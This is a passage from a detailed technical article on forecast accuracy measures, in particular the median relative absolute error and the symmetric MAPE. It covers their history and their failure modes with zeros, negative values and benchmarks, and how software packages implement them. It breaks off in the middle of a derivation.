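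In 1992 the statistician Patrick Thompson questioned whether results from the M-competition series could be generalised. He argued that the series were not a random sample, and he had reservations about using them as a population. Armstrong and Collopy replied that such research would have little point if nobody could generalise from it, and that their conclusions about forecasting methods had held up on four other data sets. They cited no such evidence for their conclusions about error measures, but offered to help anyone who wanted to repeat the study on other data.

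Ahlburg found the results disturbing for people who forecast only a few series, as demographers often do, and called their choice of measure and method "something of a craps shoot". He doubted that managers could interpret the MdRAE and suggested Fildes's measure, taken relative to a benchmark, for small samples. Of 17 papers on population forecasts he looked at, ten used the MAPE, and none justified its choice of measure. Chatfield thought that recommending three measures for three situations was perhaps too complicated. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy argued instead that no single measure could be enough and that forecasters should study the whole joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. Armstrong and Collopy answered that having many measures lets people pick the ones that confirm their existing beliefs, as had happened in the debate over the first M-competition, and that researchers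 should choose and justify a measure in advance.

Both 1992 studies rejected the mean square error and its square root for comparisons across series. Armstrong and Fildes made that case together in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* (1995), against a proposal to use a generalised form of the mean square error. Makridakis and Hibon disagreed in part. In their working paper *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, they preferred the symmetric MAPE and the mean square error for reporting a single method's results. To compare a method with a benchmark, they recommended subtracting its MAPE from that of Naive2. Subtraction avoids the RAE's division by a small benchmark error, but it treats an improvement from 12% to 9% as equal to one from 4% to 1%, while the ratios would be 0.75 and 0.25.

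## Where MdRAE misleads

The best-known trouble with the RAE comes from dividing by the error of the no-change forecast. When a series barely moves, that error is tiny, so an ordinary miss produces an enormous ratio. Suppose a price goes from 50.00 to 50.01 and a method had forecast 50.50. The method missed by 0.49, about 1%, but its RAE is 49. If the price had stayed at 50.00, the RAE would be infinite, or 0/0 if the method had also forecast 50.00. Subtracting one error from the other avoids this division.

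### How often the denominator is too small

Armstrong and Collopy counted how many of the RAEs in their 1992 study fell outside the range from 0.01 to 10. The table gives these counts as percentages of the RAEs for all methods on all series.

| Data and horizon | Below 0.01 | Above 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, 1 year ahead | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Annual, 6 years ahead | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
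| Annual, cumulated over the horizons | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Quarterly, 8 quarters ahead | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Quarterly, cumulated over the horizons | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

These shares are small. If a method's errors and the benchmark's were unrelated and followed the same normal distribution, 6.3% of the ratios would exceed 10. The actual share is lower, probably because all methods miss the same shocks, so their errors tend to be large or small together. But even 3.3% matters in a small test. A method tested on 20 quarterly series would have at least one ratio above 10 about half the time. A single ratio of 100 adds 5 to the arithmetic mean of 20 ratios.

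Adding up the errors over several horizons before dividing removed most of the extreme ratios, but it made the rankings less reliable for forecasts one period ahead. Armstrong and Collopy ranked the methods on each subsample by the geometric mean of the cumulative RAEs and compared these rankings with the full-sample ranking for one-period-ahead forecasts. The average correlation was 0.51, against 0.77 with ordinary one-period RAEs. For the longest horizon, cumulating was about as good as using that horizon alone (0.69 against 0.65). This surprised them, but a cumulative RAE mostly reflects the longer horizons, so it is a poor guide to accuracy one period ahead.

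The 1992 counts come from annual and quarterly economic and demographic series, which usually change from one period to the next. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Anne Koehler chose three series of other kinds: the M3 series N0472, the monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, and the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. They forecast each with the historical mean, the no-change forecast and two kinds of exponential smoothing, and calculated the usual measures on both the fitting data and hold-out data. Many of the results were infinite or undefined, and only MASE, a measure they were proposing, was usable on all three series.

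Of the three problem series, the Disney and lubricant series contain exact zeros, which also cause division by zero in percentage errors. N0472 has no zeros, but some consecutive values are equal, so the no-change error one step ahead is sometimes zero. Hyndman and Koehler also got undefined values for the no-change forecast itself. Its MdRAE is 1 by definition, because each error is divided by itself, but a computer returns an undefined value when it divides zero by zero.

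The MdRAE for the hold-out months of the lubricant series was infinite. A median is infinite only if at least half the ratios are, so the no-change forecast must have been exactly right in at least half of those months, presumably because it forecast zero and the firm sold nothing.

Hyndman and Koehler argue that such series are not unusual. This is plausible for repeated values, because rounding alone can produce them. Suppose the monthly changes in a series follow a normal distribution and a statistical office rounds the published values. If the rounding unit is half the standard deviation of the changes, about 20% of the published changes are exactly zero. If it is 1.5 times the standard deviation, about half are. Some series stay the same for months even without rounding, such as prices that shops revise once or twice a year and interest rates that central banks set.

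Their tables, however, take the median across the periods of a single series, where one run of zeros can make most of the ratios unusable. This is much less likely when the median is taken across a varied collection, because half the series would have to stay unchanged at the same horizon. But a company that forecasts thousands of spare parts has a collection in which most series are like the lubricant series.

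### Why the mean of the ratios is infinite

The problem with a plain average of RAEs extends beyond a few awkward series. If the outcome can fall anywhere near the last known value, the RAE has an infinite expected value for any forecast other than no change.

To see this, call the last value L and the forecast F, and let g be the distance between them. Suppose the probability density of the outcome is at least c everywhere within a distance d of L, where d is no more than g/2. If the outcome lands at a distance x from L, with x smaller than d, then the benchmark's error is x and the method's error is at least g − x, which is at least g/2. So

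RAE ≥ g / (2x)

The outcomes between a tiny distance s and the distance d, on both sides of L, therefore contribute to the expected value at least

2c × (integral from s to d of g / (2x) dx) = c × g × ln(d / s)

As s shrinks towards zero, the logarithm grows without limit, and so does the expected RAE. The only exception is the no-change forecast, because its g is zero and its RAE is always 1.

Averaging RAEs over a large enough test would thus rank the no-change forecast above every other method, even a perfect model of the series. For example, a random walk with drift might add 0.5 and a normal shock with a standard deviation of 1 to the previous value at each step. The best forecast one step ahead is then the last value plus 0.5. Winsorizing the RAEs at 10 gives this forecast a long-run average of about 1.6, which makes it look 60% worse than no change. A limit of 100 gives about 2.4,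 and each further tenfold increase adds another 0.8.

The geometric mean avoids this problem because the logarithm grows in magnitude so slowly as a number approaches zero that its average stays finite. It still fails on exact zeros, and Chen and colleagues note that the tester has to exclude them.

Infinite averages also invalidate the usual test of whether two methods differ by more than chance, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. The test takes the difference between the two methods' scores in each period, averages these differences, and divides by the standard deviation of that average. If the methods are equally accurate, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, but only if the scores have a finite mean and variance.

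Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, simulated how a test of whether two models forecast equally well behaves under different error measures. The simulated series depended equally on two variables, and each model used one of them, so neither model was better. Franses fitted the models to 1,000 values, forecast the next 1,000 one step at a time, and repeated this 10,000 times. With squared, absolute and scaled errors, the test statistic followed the normal distribution. With errors relative to the no-change forecast, its distribution was far from normal and changed shape when the two variables had different averages. The same happened with both kinds of percentage error.

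Franses lists the MdRAE among the summaries of these badly behaved ratios, but the simulation is evidence against averaging them, and a median can be used even when the average isn't finite. In the drift example, the MdRAE of 100 independent forecasts would have a standard error of about 0.04. Testers who use the MdRAE still need a different test, such as one based on ranks or on counting wins.

### How far the median protects

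Infinite ratios go to the end of the sorted list, where their number affects the median but their size does not. If 20% of the ratios are infinite, the MdRAE is the value that 62.5% of the finite ratios fall below, rather than 50%, since 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. If 40% are infinite, it is the value that 83% of the finite ratios fall below. Suppose the finite ratios are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. The MdRAE is then 0.90 with no infinite ratios, 1.03 with 20% and 1.23 with 40%.

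When the benchmark is exactly right and the method is not, the ratio of their errors is infinite and counts as a loss for the method. This is fair in one sense, because the benchmark did better, but a near miss then counts as much as a large one. Once half the ratios are infinite, the median is infinite too. Winsorizing would make it finite, but if more than half the ratios are infinite, the result is the upper limit itself, whatever the method forecast.

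Sales of spare parts and other intermittent series easily reach that point because they contain many exact zeros. Suppose a part sells nothing in seven months out of ten and 2, 4 and 4 units in the other three, an average of one a month. One method forecasts 1 every month and another forecasts 0. The table gives their MdRAEs for two possible sales figures in the last month before the forecasts begin, counting 0/0 as 1.

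| Last known value | MdRAE when forecasting 1 | MdRAE when forecasting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |

With a last value of 0, the no-change forecast is exactly right in the seven empty months, so seven of the ten ratios for a forecast of 1 are infinite. With a last value of 4, the no-change forecast is wrong in those months, and the forecast of 0 gets an MdRAE of zero, a perfect score. A storekeeper who relied on the forecast of 0 would never stock the part. In both rows it scores better than the forecast of 1, even though the forecast of 1 gets the ten-month total exactly right.

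Hewamalage and colleagues warn that all measures built on absolute errors favor constant zeros in this way. Mean absolute error is also lower for the forecast of 0 (1.0) than for the forecast of 1 (1.4). The MdRAE also depends on whether the last month before the test had a sale.

### What the median leaves out

The MdRAE is exactly right in one situation, when the method's errors and the benchmark's errors both average zero and together follow a joint normal distribution, with standard deviations S for the method and T for the benchmark. If each error is divided by its own standard deviation, the two results are interchangeable, so each has the smaller absolute value half the time. The method's RAE is therefore below S/T half the time, which makes S/T the median. S/T is also the ratio of the two root mean square errors, and of the two mean absolute errors. This holds however closely the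 method's errors and the benchmark's are correlated.

The result fails if the benchmark is biased, as it is on any series with a trend. In the random walk with drift, the no-change forecast is too low by 0.5 on average. The correct forecast has an RAE below r, for r less than 1, when the series changes by between 0.5 / (1 + r) and 0.5 / (1 − r). For r = 0.734 these limits are 0.29 and 1.88, and the change falls between them half the time. So the MdRAE is about 0.73, which suggests a 27% gain over the no-change forecast.

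The mean absolute error improves by much less. The correct forecast's error is 0.5 smaller than the benchmark's in the 50% of steps where the series rises by more than 0.5, and 0.5 larger in the 31% where the series falls. In the other 19%, the gains and losses almost cancel out. The average gain is close to 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.31), or about 0.10. The benchmark's mean absolute error is 0.90, so the correct forecast reduces it by 11%.

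The difference between 27% and 11% comes from the 40% of steps on which no change was the better forecast. The ratios for these steps are all above 1, and therefore above the median, so the MdRAE doesn't depend on how badly the method did on them. A forecaster can exploit this by exaggerating the drift. The table gives long-run scores for the correct forecast, which adds 0.5 to the last value, and for one that adds 0.7.

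| Forecast change | MdRAE | GMRAE | Percent Better | Mean absolute error, relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the true drift | 0.73 | 0.89 | 60% | 0.89 |
| 0.7, too high | 0.70 | 0.90 | 56% | 0.91 |

The exaggerated forecast is worse on every measure except the MdRAE. It is closer when the series rises a lot, and those steps determine the median, while its larger errors when the series falls don't affect it. This doesn't happen on a random walk without drift, where any other forecast is less accurate than no change more than half the time and so has an MdRAE above 1.

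The overstatement persists at longer horizons. Four steps ahead, the drift adds up to 2 and the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 2. The correct forecast has an MdRAE of 0.52, but its mean absolute error is 0.68 times the benchmark's.

The MdRAE can also differ from the ratio of average errors when the two methods' errors have differently shaped distributions. Davydenko and Fildes compare a method whose errors are mostly small but occasionally very large (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom) with a benchmark whose errors are normally distributed with the same variance. The two have equal root mean square errors, but the ratio of mean absolute errors is 0.80 and the GMRAE is 0.69. The MdRAE also works out at 0.69. Whether the method is 31% better, 20% better or no better depends on how much rare large errors matter.

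Some users care mostly about large errors. Armstrong and Collopy give as examples forecasts of droughts, floods and hurricanes, of electricity shortages, and of the cash flow of a financially weak company, and say that their study ignores large errors. They describe the median as an extreme way of trimming the data, since it removes every value except the middle one. In a commentary printed with their reply, the finance researcher Stephen Taylor thought that people who forecast market prices would find trimming dubious, because sudden large price changes are real events with important consequences.

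The median of a set of errors can fall while the mean rises. According to Davydenko and Fildes, several studies of companies whose staff adjust computer forecasts by hand found that the adjustments lowered the median APE but raised the MAPE. This would happen if most adjustments helped a little and a few made forecasts much worse, or if the harmful adjustments were to products with very low sales, where an error of a few units is a huge percentage. MdRAE divides errors by a different quantity than the median APE does, but someone who saw only a lower MdRAE also couldn't tell whether the largest errors had grown.

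### Weak and strong benchmarks

An MdRAE of 0.7 sounds like the work of a good method, but on some series almost anything can achieve it. Suppose a series fluctuates around a fixed average, and each value has a correlation of ρ with the one before. If its values depend on the past only through the previous one, the best forecast one step ahead starts from the average and adds ρ times the last deviation from it. With V for the variance of the series, this forecast has an error variance of (1 − ρ²) × V. The no-change forecast has one of 2 × (1 − ρ) × V. If the shocks are normal, the errors meet the conditions under which the MdRAE equals the ratio of standard deviations, so

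lowest honest MdRAE = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

| Correlation between neighbouring values | MdRAE of the best forecast |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |

With a correlation of 0, the series is pure noise and the best forecast is its average. This simple forecast appears to beat the benchmark by 29%. With a correlation of 0.9, even an expert with perfect knowledge of the series beats the benchmark by only 3%. Comparing MdRAEs from studies that used different data therefore gives little evidence about which method is better.

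Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate the first row of the table with a series that zigzags, so that a high value usually follows a low one and the no-change forecast is nearly always wrong. A model with a mean absolute error of 0.41 had a mean RAE of 0.25 on this series, while a model with a slightly smaller mean absolute error on another series had a mean RAE of 4.46. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because a few tiny denominators can make a mean of RAEs large.

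A trend similarly weakens the no-change forecast, and more so at longer horizons. If a series rises by 10 a month and a method forecasts a rise of only 5, the method misses by 5 after one month, 10 after two and 90 after eighteen. The no-change forecast misses by twice as much each time, so the MdRAE is 0.5 at every horizon, even though a manager might reasonably be unhappy with a forecast that missed half the company's growth.

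On many business series, however, the no-change forecast is hard to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* cites a 1984 study by Steven Schnaars of 98 series of annual consumer product sales. For forecasts up to five years ahead, the no-change forecast was as accurate as any of the five other methods he tried. When the benchmark is this accurate, good methods have MdRAEs close to 1, and modest errors produce large ratios.

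The no-change forecast is not always competitive, so Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a benchmark that is. Scores near 1 would then mean something similar on different data. But a more accurate benchmark has smaller errors, so more of the denominators would be small. Ahlburg defended the no-change forecast in 1992, arguing that forecasters often have it in mind, but thought other fields might need other benchmarks. Ahlburg's example was Nico Keilman's 1991 study of population forecasts, which used the population of the year before the last known one as its benchmark.

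Whatever the benchmark, halving an error from 4 units to 2 halves its ratio to the benchmark's error, just as halving one from 4,000 to 2,000 does. The MdRAE is the median of these ratios, so either improvement affects it only if it happens near the middle of the sorted ratios.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Armstrong and Collopy defended the RAE on the grounds that it adjusts for how much a series changes, and that series that change a lot are harder to forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues likewise consider relative errors useful for averaging over series that differ in how hard they are to forecast.

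This defence works very well under the conditions that make the MdRAE exactly right. For example, 100 series might have typical changes ranging from 0.1% to 50%, and a method's errors might have a standard deviation 0.9 times the benchmark's on each one. Each series' RAE then has a 50% chance of being below 0.9, so the MdRAE over all 100 is about 0.9. The MAPE would depend almost entirely on the few most volatile series.

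The defence is weaker for a single forecast, because the benchmark's error in one period is a poor measure of how hard that period was to forecast. Every step of a random walk with normal shocks is equally hard to forecast, yet the no-change error is less than a tenth of a standard deviation in 8% of steps and more than two standard deviations in 5%. The RAE therefore counts small steps as easy and large ones as hard, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Taking the median over many series removes much of this noise. Dividing by an average of many no-change errors, as MASE does, avoids most of it.

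## How sMAPE is defined, and what it does with zeros and negative numbers

The sMAPE uses no benchmark, so it works for a series whose values don't change. Problems arise when its denominator, the average of the actual value and the forecast, is close to zero or negative.

Forecasters proposed this denominator to repair two faults of the MAPE. If a shop forecasts sales of 10 and sells 1, its percentage error is 900%, and if it sells none, the error is infinite. The sMAPE gives 164% and 200%. The MAPE also changes when the actual value and the forecast trade places, which Makridakis illustrated in 1993 with the numbers 150 and 100. An actual value of 150 and a forecast of 100 give an error of 50/150, or 33%. An actual value of 100 and a forecast of 150 give 50/100, or 50%. The average of the two numbers is 125 either way, so the sMAPE is 50/125, or 40%, in both cases. (This is not the same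 as treating high and low forecasts of one actual value alike.)

Most forecasters now write the formula like this:

sMAPE = (100 / n) × sum of ( |A − F| / ((|A| + |F|) / 2) )

Neither Armstrong, who published the idea first, nor Makridakis, who gave it its name, wrote the denominator this way.

### Five publications, four denominators

Hyndman traces the measure's history in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight. Armstrong introduced it in a 1985 textbook as the "adjusted MAPE", and Benito Flores halved it in 1986. Armstrong and Collopy left it out of their 1992 study, and a year later Makridakis proposed almost the same measure without crediting Armstrong. Makridakis and Hibon returned to Armstrong's formula in their report on M3, again without citing him. In 2004 Zhuo Chen and Yuhong Yang gave the version above in an unpublished working paper.

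The table shows what each version divides the absolute error by, with abs(x) for the size of x without its sign.

| Version | Denominator | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 1985 | (A + F) / 2 | any number, positive or negative |
| Flores, 1986 | A + F | any number, positive or negative |
| Makridakis, 1993 | abs(A + F) / 2 | 0% upwards, without limit |
| Makridakis and Hibon, 2000 (M3) | (A + F) / 2 | any number, positive or negative |
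| Chen and Yang, 2004 | (abs(A) + abs(F)) / 2 | 0% to 200% |

If no actual value or forecast is negative, all five versions give the same result, except Flores's, which gives half as much. Armstrong gave the range as 0 to 200%, which is correct for such data but not in general. Flores gave an upper limit of 100%, and Makridakis and Hibon gave a range of −200% to 200%. Only Chen and Yang stated the range of their formula correctly. Hyndman suspects that Chen and Yang's version is the one Armstrong and Makridakis had in mind.

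### Negative forecasts

Suppose the actual value is 100 and two methods forecast −200 and −300. Both forecasts are far off, and the second is worse, with an error of 400 compared with 300 for the first. The averages of the forecast and the actual value are −50 for the first method and −100 for the second.

| Version | Forecast of −200 | Forecast of −300 |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1985 and M3 | −600% | −400% |
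| Flores 1986 | −300% | −200% |
| Makridakis 1993 | 600% | 400% |
| Chen and Yang 2004 | 200% | 200% |

With the 1993 formula, a larger error can get a better score. If the actual value is 100, the score is infinite for a forecast of −100, where the denominator is zero, and falls as the forecast drops further below −100. A forecast of minus one million would score 200.04%.

The M3 formula can give a forecast a score below zero, which is better than the 0% a perfect forecast gets. Hyndman and Koehler objected in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that a measure meant to be absolute should not be able to be negative. Scores can also fall outside the range of −200% to 200% that Makridakis and Hibon gave. If the actual value is positive and the forecast is negative, the error is the sum of their sizes, while A + F is only the difference between their sizes. The error is therefore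 larger than the size of A + F, so the score is above 200% or below −200%, or undefined if A + F is zero.

Taking the absolute values of the actual and forecast values separately in the denominator limits the ratio to 200%, because the difference between two numbers is never larger than the sum of their absolute values. The ratio reaches 200% when the two values have opposite signs or when exactly one of them is zero. One drawback is that forecasts of −200 and −300 get the same error when the actual value is positive.

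It also makes sMAPE nearly useless for data that often change sign, such as the returns on a share. Suppose a share loses 0.1% in a month. A forecast of a 0.1% gain is off by 0.2 percentage points and scores 200%, while a forecast of a 10% loss is off by 9.9 points and scores slightly better, at 196%.

### The M3 figures that nobody can reproduce

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the M3 formula had no absolute values in its denominator because every series was positive. However, Hyndman reports that some of the forecasts submitted to M3 were negative.

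A single negative forecast can change a method's overall sMAPE noticeably. Each method supplied about 37,000 forecasts. If one of them was −99 for an actual value of 100, the M3 formula would divide the error of 199 by 0.5 and give 39,800%, which would raise the method's overall sMAPE by about 1.1 percentage points. A forecast of −101 would lower it by about as much. If the formula took the absolute values of the forecast and the actual value separately, either forecast would add 0.005 points. Such a pair of values is improbable, but the best two methods in the table below were only 0.18 points apart in the published results.

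Hyndman could not reproduce the published figures from the archived forecasts with any definition of sMAPE. The table compares the published figures with his recalculation, which uses separate absolute values. Theta was the best method in M3 by sMAPE, and the other six sets of forecasts came from commercial forecasting programs.

| Method | Published sMAPE | Recalculated sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 | 12.76 |
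| ForecastPro | 13.19 | 13.06 |
| ForecastX | 13.49 | 13.09 |
| B-J Automatic | 14.01 | 13.72 |
| Autobox 2 | 14.41 | 13.82 |
| Autobox 1 | 15.23 | 15.20 |
| Autobox 3 | 15.33 | 15.46 |

The seven methods rank in the same order in both columns, so the unexplained discrepancy has little effect on the ranking. The gaps between methods are less reliable, since ForecastPro's lead over ForecastX shrinks from 0.30 points to 0.03.

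The difference may come from how the errors were averaged rather than from the denominator. Hyndman averaged the errors within each series and then averaged the series, which gives every series the same weight. If the organisers averaged all the individual forecasts at once, a monthly series with 18 forecasts counted three times as much as a yearly one with 6. This would raise the figure for methods that did worse on monthly series than on the rest, and lower it for methods that did better on them. That would be consistent with a table in which six figures fall and one rises, but Hyndman wrote that he was not sure how the organisers had done the calculation.

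### When the actual value is zero

If the actual value is 0, the error is the forecast itself and the denominator is half the forecast, so every positive forecast scores 200%. For a month without sales, a forecast of 0.01 units gets the same score as a forecast of 1,000. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, lists this among the reasons for calling the measure "either unnecessary or dangerous".

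Small values cause a milder form of the same problem. *Lost in Serialization* gives the example of an actual value of 0.1 and a forecast of 0.2, which score 66.7% although they differ by only 0.1. Chen and colleagues count the upper limit as an advantage over the MAPE, because it stops a single forecast from dominating the average. But in a series with typical errors of 10%, one month at 200% still counts as much as 20 ordinary months.

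When the actual value and the forecast are both 0, the score is 0/0, which is undefined, so the tester needs a rule for these cases. The rule can decide which forecast scores better. The spare part in the earlier example sells nothing in seven months out of ten and 2, 4 and 4 units in the other three. A forecast of 1 every month scores 200% in the seven empty months, 67% in the month with 2 sales and 120% in each month with 4, an average of 171%. A forecast of 0 every month scores 200% in the three months with sales, and its average depends on how the rule treats the other seven.

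| Rule for 0/0 | Forecast of 0 | Forecast of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0% | 60% | 171% |
| Drop it and average the remaining months | 200% | 171% |
| No rule | undefined | 171% |

The forecast of 0 is far better under one rule and worse under another. Wikipedia's article *Symmetric mean absolute percentage error* says that forecasters usually ignore a 0/0 term, but this doesn't settle what to divide by. Leaving out the seven terms gives 60% if the sum is still divided by ten and 200% if it is divided by three.

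Counting 0/0 as 0% is fair to a forecast that was exactly right, but it makes the score jump when the forecast is even slightly off. In a month when the actual value is 0, a forecast of 0 scores 0% and a forecast of 0.01 scores 200%. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, takes the more cautious approach of reporting the undefined cases and where they occur, instead of silently replacing them with a constant.

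Competition organisers can avoid zeros and negative numbers by choosing their data. The M4 collection excluded negative, zero and near-zero values, according to *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026). This makes sMAPE usable on M4, but the results don't show how the methods would perform on series with many zeros, such as demand for spare parts.

### Scales without a true zero

Converting sales from dollars to euros multiplies every number by the same factor, which cancels, so the sMAPE stays the same. Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin moves the zero point, which changes the sMAPE. If the temperature is 20°C and the forecast was 22°C, the sMAPE is 2/21, or 9.5%. In kelvin the same two temperatures are 293.15 and 295.15, and the sMAPE is 0.7%. A forecast of 1°C for a day that reached −1°C is also 2 degrees off, but it scores 200% in Celsius and 0.7% in kelvin.

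The choice of temperature scale can change which method has the lower sMAPE. Suppose one day reaches 1°C and another 30°C. Method X forecasts 3°C and 30°C, so it is 2 degrees off on the cold day and exactly right on the hot one. Method Y forecasts 1°C and 20°C, so it is exactly right on the cold day and 10 degrees off on the hot one.

| | sMAPE in Celsius | sMAPE in kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| Method X | 50% | 0.4% |
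| Method Y | 20% | 1.7% |

Y has the lower sMAPE in Celsius and X has the lower sMAPE in kelvin, although the forecasts and the weather are the same. This fault comes from the MAPE and affects any series whose zero is set by convention, such as an index of business confidence that puts neutral opinion at 0 in one country and at 100 in another.

### A floor under the denominator

For data with zeros, some forecasters keep the sMAPE but stop its denominator from getting too small. In 2017 Suilin proposed a modified version, the msMAPE, which Hewamalage and colleagues give in this form:

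msMAPE = (200 / n) × sum of ( |A − F| / max(|A| + |F| + ε, 0.5 + ε) )

Here ε is a small constant, normally 0.1, and max takes the larger of the two quantities. The denominator is therefore at least 0.6, so 0/0 becomes 0/0.6, or 0%. The table shows the effect when the actual value is 0.

| Forecast | sMAPE | msMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0% |
| 0.01 | 200% | 3% |
| 1 | 200% | 182% |
| 1,000 | 200% | 200% |

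The floor removes the jump in error between forecasts of 0 and 0.01. It changes little else for a shop that counts whole units, because a forecast of 1 is already well above the floor.

*Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) used Suilin's version on two collections that contain zeros, one of electricity data and one of web page visits. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) also uses it, with ε set to 0.1 because both of its data sets have values close to zero.

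Hewamalage and colleagues object that the right floor depends on the size of the data. A floor of 0.5 is negligible for a series that reaches 1,000 but large for one that stays between 0 and 1. The floor also makes the score depend on the unit of measurement, which the ordinary sMAPE does not. A forecast of 1 unit for a month without sales scores 182%. If the firm records sales in thousands, the same forecast is 0.001 and scores 0.3%.

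They also compare the floor to Winsorizing, and object that the resulting average no longer estimates the mean or the median of anything. Nobody has worked out the statistical properties of the msMAPE, and above the threshold it treats high and low forecasts as unevenly as the sMAPE does. These are good reasons not to use it for ranking methods, but it is adequate for a tester who only needs a number that doesn't break and whose series all have a similar size.

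The name "msMAPE" is also confusing because it refers to more than one measure. Chen and colleagues use it for an earlier measure, from Chen and Yang's 2004 paper, that adds an extra term to the denominator. *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025), part of a special feature on the symmetric MAPE in the practitioners' journal *Foresight*, proposed another msMAPE for both intermittent series and series with large values, as long as no value or forecast is negative. *Know Your Errors!* (Kolassa, 2025), a reply to Smyl, urged forecasters to run simulations to find out what any error measure does before they rely on it.

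### What forecasting software computes

Software has largely settled on Chen and Yang's separate absolute values, but programs still differ on the factor of 2 and on 0/0.

Lightning AI's *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error (SMAPE)* describes the function in TorchMetrics, a library for people who train neural networks. The function ranges from 0 to 2 and sets a tiny minimum for the denominator, so 0/0 counts as 0. The function in Hugging Face's evaluation library has the same factor of 2 and a similar minimum. The forecasting program Prophet also follows Chen and Yang, according to Quantargo's *smape*, a manual page for Prophet's R version.

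The R package Metrics has the same range but no floor on the denominator. R Documentation's *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* warns that a pair of zeros gives NaN ("not a number"). Because the function takes an average, one such pair makes the whole result NaN. This is inconvenient, but it alerts the user to the problem, which TorchMetrics does not do.

Oracle's software leaves out the factor of 2, so the formula in its *sMAPE* divides by the sum of the absolute values instead of their average and has a maximum of 100%. *CAPTURe* (2025), a test of how well AI models count objects in pictures, also uses this version. The pair of 150 and 100 scores 40% by the usual formula and 20% by Oracle's, so a reader comparing sMAPEs from different programs can mistake a difference in formulas for a twofold difference in accuracy.

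permetrics' *SMAPE* documents a Python library that offers both formulas, each as a fraction or a percentage, and counts 0/0 as 0 in all four. It credits the version with a maximum of 100% to Makridakis in 1993, though by Hyndman's account it was Flores who halved the measure, and Makridakis's formula had the factor of 2. In sktime, the symmetric version is an option that is off by default. sktime's *mean absolute percentage error* is the manual page for a function that returns the ordinary MAPE unless the user sets "symmetric" to true.

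## Whether sMAPE is symmetric, and which forecast it rewards

Makridakis called his measure symmetric because swapping the actual value and the forecast doesn't change it. Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, instead kept the actual value fixed and compared forecasts equally far above and below it. By that test, the ordinary MAPE is symmetric but the sMAPE is not. Koehler made the same point in a 2001 commentary on the M3-Competition.

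### Equal misses on either side

The table gives both measures for forecast errors of 10 and 50 units. The top four rows have the same actual value, as in Goodwin and Lawton's comparison, and the bottom four have the same forecast.

| Actual value | Forecast | The forecast is | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | too high | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 90 | too low | 10% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 150 | too high | 50% | 40% |
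| 100 | 50 | too low | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 100 | too high | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 110 | 100 | too low | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 100 | too high | 100% | 66.7% |
| 150 | 100 | too low | 33.3% | 40% |

If two forecasts miss an actual value of 100 by the same amount, one low and one high, the low one gets the worse sMAPE because it makes the denominator smaller. This is the usual basis for the complaint that sMAPE favours high forecasts. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) mapped the forecasts that produce equal errors and called the measure "significantly biased toward the large forecasts". For an actual value of 100, every forecast from 60 to about 167 has an sMAPE of 50% or less, while the same limit on the MAPE allows forecasts from 50 to 150.

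The lower half of the table shows the opposite. When the forecast is 100, the sMAPE is larger if the forecast turns out too high than if it turns out too low. The same is true of the MAPE, by a wider margin (100% against 33.3% for a miss of 50). These rows are closer to the real situation, because a forecaster has to choose one number before the outcome is known. They show why the MAPE favours low forecasts even though it treats forecasts of 110 and 90 alike when the actual value is 100.

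Armstrong complained in 1985 that the MAPE limits the error of low forecasts but not of high ones. Chen and colleagues take him to want a measure on which the worst possible low forecast, zero, is as bad as the worst possible high one, which is infinitely large. The sMAPE meets that condition, since its error is 200% at both extremes. But they consider it more natural to compare forecasts that are equally far above and below the actual value, and the sMAPE gives those forecasts different errors.

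*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, wrongly states that overestimates and underestimates of the same magnitude contribute equally to the sMAPE. The first two rows of the table show that they don't. Hyndman and Koehler made a different mistake in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, writing that the MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily. Hyndman later corrected this on Hyndsight, since the heavier penalty falls on negative errors, when the forecast is too high. He thinks they had probably been treating a forecast that is too high as a positive error. Some forecasters do define errors that way, and the textbook chapter *Error measures* also subtracts demand from the forecast.

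Hyndman doesn't find the argument about symmetry very useful, because whether symmetry matters, and on which scale, "depends entirely on the problem". This seems right. If a baker loses a dollar on every unsold roll and a dollar on every missed sale, forecasts of 150 and 50 rolls cost the same when demand is 100. The sMAPE scores them 40% and 66.7%, so it is a poor guide to the baker's losses. It suits exchange rates better. Suppose a euro costs 1.25 dollars and the forecast was 1.00. The sMAPE is 22.2%, and it is still 22.2% if the forecaster quotes the same rates as 0.80 and 1.00 euros per dollar. The MAPE is 20% in dollars per euro and 25% in euros per dollar.

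### A logarithm in disguise

The exchange-rate example works because, for positive numbers, the sMAPE depends only on the ratio of the actual value to the forecast. Let r be the natural logarithm of A/F. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by F gives

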